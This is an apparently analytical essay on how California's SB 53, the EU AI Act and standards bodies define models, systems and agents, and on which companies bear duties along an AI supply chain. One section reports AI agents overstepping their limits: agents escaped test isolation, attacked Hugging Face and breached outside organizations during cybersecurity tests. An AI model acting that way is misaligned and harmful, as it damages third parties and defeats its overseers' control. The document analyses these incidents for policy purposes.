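California's law on frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), centers on the model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose ("foundation") model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer, and a frontier developer as someone who trains one. But the law defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of machine-based system, in words very close to Europe's definition of an "AI system". A lawyer who assumed the term meant the same thing in both jurisdictions could easily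 apply a duty to the wrong thing.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes voluntary standards. The web page for its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* refers to "agents capable of autonomous actions" without a stricter definition. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that the program supports US participation in international standards bodies, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. A related request for public comments, announced in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, is closer to engineers' usage because it describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools.

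Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), also voluntary, focuses on multi-step planning. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard for AI terms, has the broadest definition. The OECD's definition of an AI system is nearly the same as the EU's.

| Text | Term | Decisive words or test | Does it include the harness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | No |
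| EU AI Act | AI system | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Yes, as a component |
| European Commission's answer on agents | AI agent | "not legally defined" | Usually, as part of an AI system |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| NIST's initiative | Agent | "capable of autonomous actions" | Not specified |
| NIST's request for comments | AI agent system | A generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools | Yes, by name |
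| Singapore's framework | Agentic AI system | Uses agents to plan over several steps toward set objectives | By implication |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI agent | An automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve goals | Not specified |

The date-bug agent would meet all of these descriptions of an agent. A thermostat arguably meets the ISO one, for the same reason that some textbooks count it as an agent. The Singapore and NIST definitions exclude a thermostat, but meeting them has few consequences because neither text creates a legal duty. The two binding laws in the table define their duties using terms other than "agent".

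### Three companies and a faulty edit

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. Company B builds a harness, connects it to A's model and sells the result under its own brand. Company C, a billing firm, uses B's agent to repair its invoicing program. The agent changes live customer records by mistake, and several hundred people pay money they didn't owe.

Under the EU Act, A is the provider of a general-purpose model. It must document the model and give B the information needed to build on it. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, A must also evaluate the model, reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

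B is the provider of an AI system, because Article 3(3) defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. B must make sure that C's staff know they are dealing with AI. If the agent also answers customers' emails, B must design it to tell the customers that it is an AI agent acting for C.

C is the deployer, the organization using the system under its authority. According to the European Commission, authority means responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used, and doesn't require technical control. C is therefore still the deployer even though B wrote the harness, and the employee who typed the request is not a separate deployer.

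None of the duties on B or C would have prevented the faulty edit. The Act's demanding rules for systems, such as risk management and human oversight, apply only to high-risk uses, and repairing an invoicing program is not one of them. Who compensates the customers depends on contracts and national law rather than on the Act. In some cases it also depends on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Member states have to adopt the directive by 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a purely financial loss like this one probably falls outside it.

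Small changes in the facts move the duties from one company to another:

| Change in the facts | Result under the EU Act | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| B sells only the harness, and C connects A's model for its own use | C is probably provider as well as deployer | Who developed the *system* |
| C uses the agent to rank job applicants, and B advertised it for any office task | B is the provider of a high-risk system | The *intended purpose* |
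| The same, but B clearly and consistently excluded hiring | C takes on the provider's duties | A change of *intended purpose* |
| B sold a high-risk hiring agent, and C alters it substantially | C takes on the provider's duties | *Substantial modification* |
| C trains A's model further | C becomes a model provider only if the change is large enough | *Modification* of the *model* |
| A sells an agent built on its own model | A has the duties for both | *Model* and *system* |

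In the first row, C's computers could be running the same software as in the original case. The only difference is which company connected the harness to the model. B might then be only a supplier of components. If its harness is free and open-source, the Commission's transparency guidelines exempt it from Article 50, provided that the harness is not itself an AI system, which is uncertain when a harness is sold alone.

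The hiring cases depend on B's paperwork. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent advertised as broadly useful would count as intended for high-risk uses too, unless its provider consistently rules them out. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements suggest otherwise. This is serious for companies that sell general-purpose agents, because they usually advertise them as broadly useful.

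For the fifth row, CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission's July 2025 guidance clarified the limit. The guidance uses computation as an indicator, with a threshold of one third of the amount used in the original training. Few customers will come near that. C could also replace the whole harness without becoming a model provider, however much the agent's behavior changed, because replacing a harness involves no training.

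In high-risk cases, companies that supply tools, services or components for the system also have responsibilities under Article 25(4), which CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) discusses. They have to agree in writing with the provider on the information and help they will give it. Draft guidance described by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, covers the provider's duty to report serious incidents and how to assess whether the system caused them. If C had become the provider by changing the purpose, it would need the suppliers' help, because it would have to investigate an agent whose model it could access only through A.

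Most of these rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU delayed the rules for hiring and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The Commission is still preparing its guidelines on Article 25, so the answers in the table could change.

California's SB 53 puts its duties on frontier developers. In the same case, A has these duties if its model is large enough, and B and C have none because they didn't train a model.

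### A new harness needs no training

Legislators count training computation because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. Like California, the EU has a threshold for the largest models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. But a new harness adds nothing to that total, even when it improves the model's results as much as the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

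Rules triggered by a release have a similar gap. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Suppose B publishes a harness six months later that makes A's model much better at some dangerous task. A doesn't have to publish a new report because it hasn't released or modified a model since, and B doesn't have to publish one because it isn't a frontier developer. A's earlier tests gave only a lower bound on what the model can do, as the section on evaluation explains, and the law doesn't clearly require anyone to update it.

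Defenders of this approach can reply that the model rules were meant to work alongside other rules. The EU's high-risk rules apply to a system however much computation was used to train its model, so a hiring agent built on a small model is still high-risk. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation don't depend on computation either. The European Commission points out that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, so the number of operations isn't the only criterion. Providers of models with systemic risk must also take agentic use into account in managing that risk, so A should have considered harnesses like B's in advance.

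That reply is convincing for the listed uses but much weaker for a general coding agent that somebody uses for cyberattacks. B wouldn't advertise attacking computers as an intended purpose, and an attacker won't carry out a deployer's duties. That leaves A's obligation to anticipate what other people will build, which depends on how well A tests its model and whether the Commission can check. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026, with 36 people in its evaluation unit.

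The size of this gap is uncertain. Switching between established coding harnesses usually changes success very little, so training computation may be a reasonable first filter, but a regulator who relied on it alone would miss the occasional large jump. Repeating the dangerous-capability tests when a much better harness appears would catch more of these jumps, but the regulator would have to decide what counts as "much better".

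### Who attacked Hugging Face?

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's systems escaped their isolation and attacked the company Hugging Face. Stan's article calls the attacker "OpenAI's rogue agent", in the singular, while Uuk's newsletter, summarizing the *Financial Times*, refers to "rogue OpenAI agents". METR counted about 700 participating agents out of roughly 1,200. Later that month Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, which happened during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's headline was *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

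These descriptions are all defensible, but they direct attention to different people and different repairs:

| Wording | Where it places the fault | What it suggests fixing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model did it | Training | The model, and every product that uses it | The tools and access that let text become action |
| A rogue agent did it | One disobedient system | Control over that system | The people who set up and supervised the test |
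| Agents did it | Many systems together | Communication among them | Why each of them joined in |
| The test was misconfigured | The people who prepared the test | The isolation of the test environment | Why the agent carried on once it reached real systems |

"Rogue" is the most loaded word here. It suggests that the software broke away from an otherwise sound arrangement and makes the company sound like a bystander, although "OpenAI's" partly corrects that. "Misconfigured" acknowledges people's role but makes the event sound like a clerical slip. A better-isolated test would have prevented the harm, but the agents would have been just as inclined to cause it.

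A sentence that named the parts would assign responsibility more fairly, for example: "During a test that OpenAI designed and ran, agents built on its models attacked an outside company." This wording is less dramatic than "rogue agent", but readers can tell who trained the model, who ran the test and what happened. OpenAI filled two of the roles in the three-company case, since it both made the model and used the agents, so most of the questions about passing duties along a chain don't arise.

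The legal status of such a test also depends on a definition. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but the European Commission notes that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase normally refers to a planned trial, and it is hard to tell from the words alone whether it includes a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident. The exclusion also wouldn't apply to a model already on sale.

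Uuk reports that by November the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. These questions go to the companies as providers, and they apply whether a model, an agent or a badly prepared test caused the incidents. California's law is less neutral. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a frontier *model* that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, although a model can do neither without a harness.

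### What developers disclose

Anyone applying these terms to a product needs to know what is in the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined public information about 30 widely used agents. Only four had safety documentation written for the agent itself. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

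Companies may test their agents and keep the results private, so a missing document doesn't prove that no test was done. The index also predates the incidents of summer 2026, and disclosure may have improved since then. Still, one would expect this pattern when the laws that require detailed disclosure require it for models. Many of the agents run on models from a few large developers, whose reports describe the model. If B relies on A's report, a customer learns how the model behaved in A's tests but nothing about B's permission rules or what B's harness deletes from the record.

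### Define the terms now, or wait?

The case for one official vocabulary is strongest where the choice of word determines who has a duty. California defines "model" almost exactly as Europe defines "system", which can already mislead a company that operates in both places. Incident reports will also be hard to combine if one company counts models, another counts agents, and a third counts failed tests. In the Hugging Face case, a database could record the same event as one incident or as 700. Where a word has no agreed meaning, the companies with the most to gain will choose its meaning themselves.

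People who would rather wait can point to how quickly the names have changed. A law written in the spring of 2023 might have regulated "agentized LLMs". The line between a workflow and an agent is still disputed, and if a legal definition depended on it, companies could get out of the rules by adding or removing a fixed step. The Commission has so far avoided this problem by applying its existing terms to agents, and its draft rule on linked systems shows that it can deal with a new design without defining a new category.

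These arguments apply to different words. Authorities could standardize the names of the parts and roles without much risk: the trained model, the software around it, the company that joined the two, and the company that uses the result. People can identify all of these without deciding what agency is. The EU Act already has serviceable terms for three of them, but none for the surrounding software. A shared term for that software would help in the first row of the three-company table, where B's position depends on whether its harness is only a component.

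Legislators do not need to define "agent" yet. They can require any AI system that deals with people to identify itself to customers, and they can write rules for controlling dangerous actions that name the actions. If they eventually write rules for agents alone, they will need a definition, but by then they should have better evidence of which feature causes the trouble. Current products often combine three features: a model chooses the steps, it has lasting access to tools, and it operates without supervision. A rule aimed at one of these features would cover different systems from a rule aimed at another.
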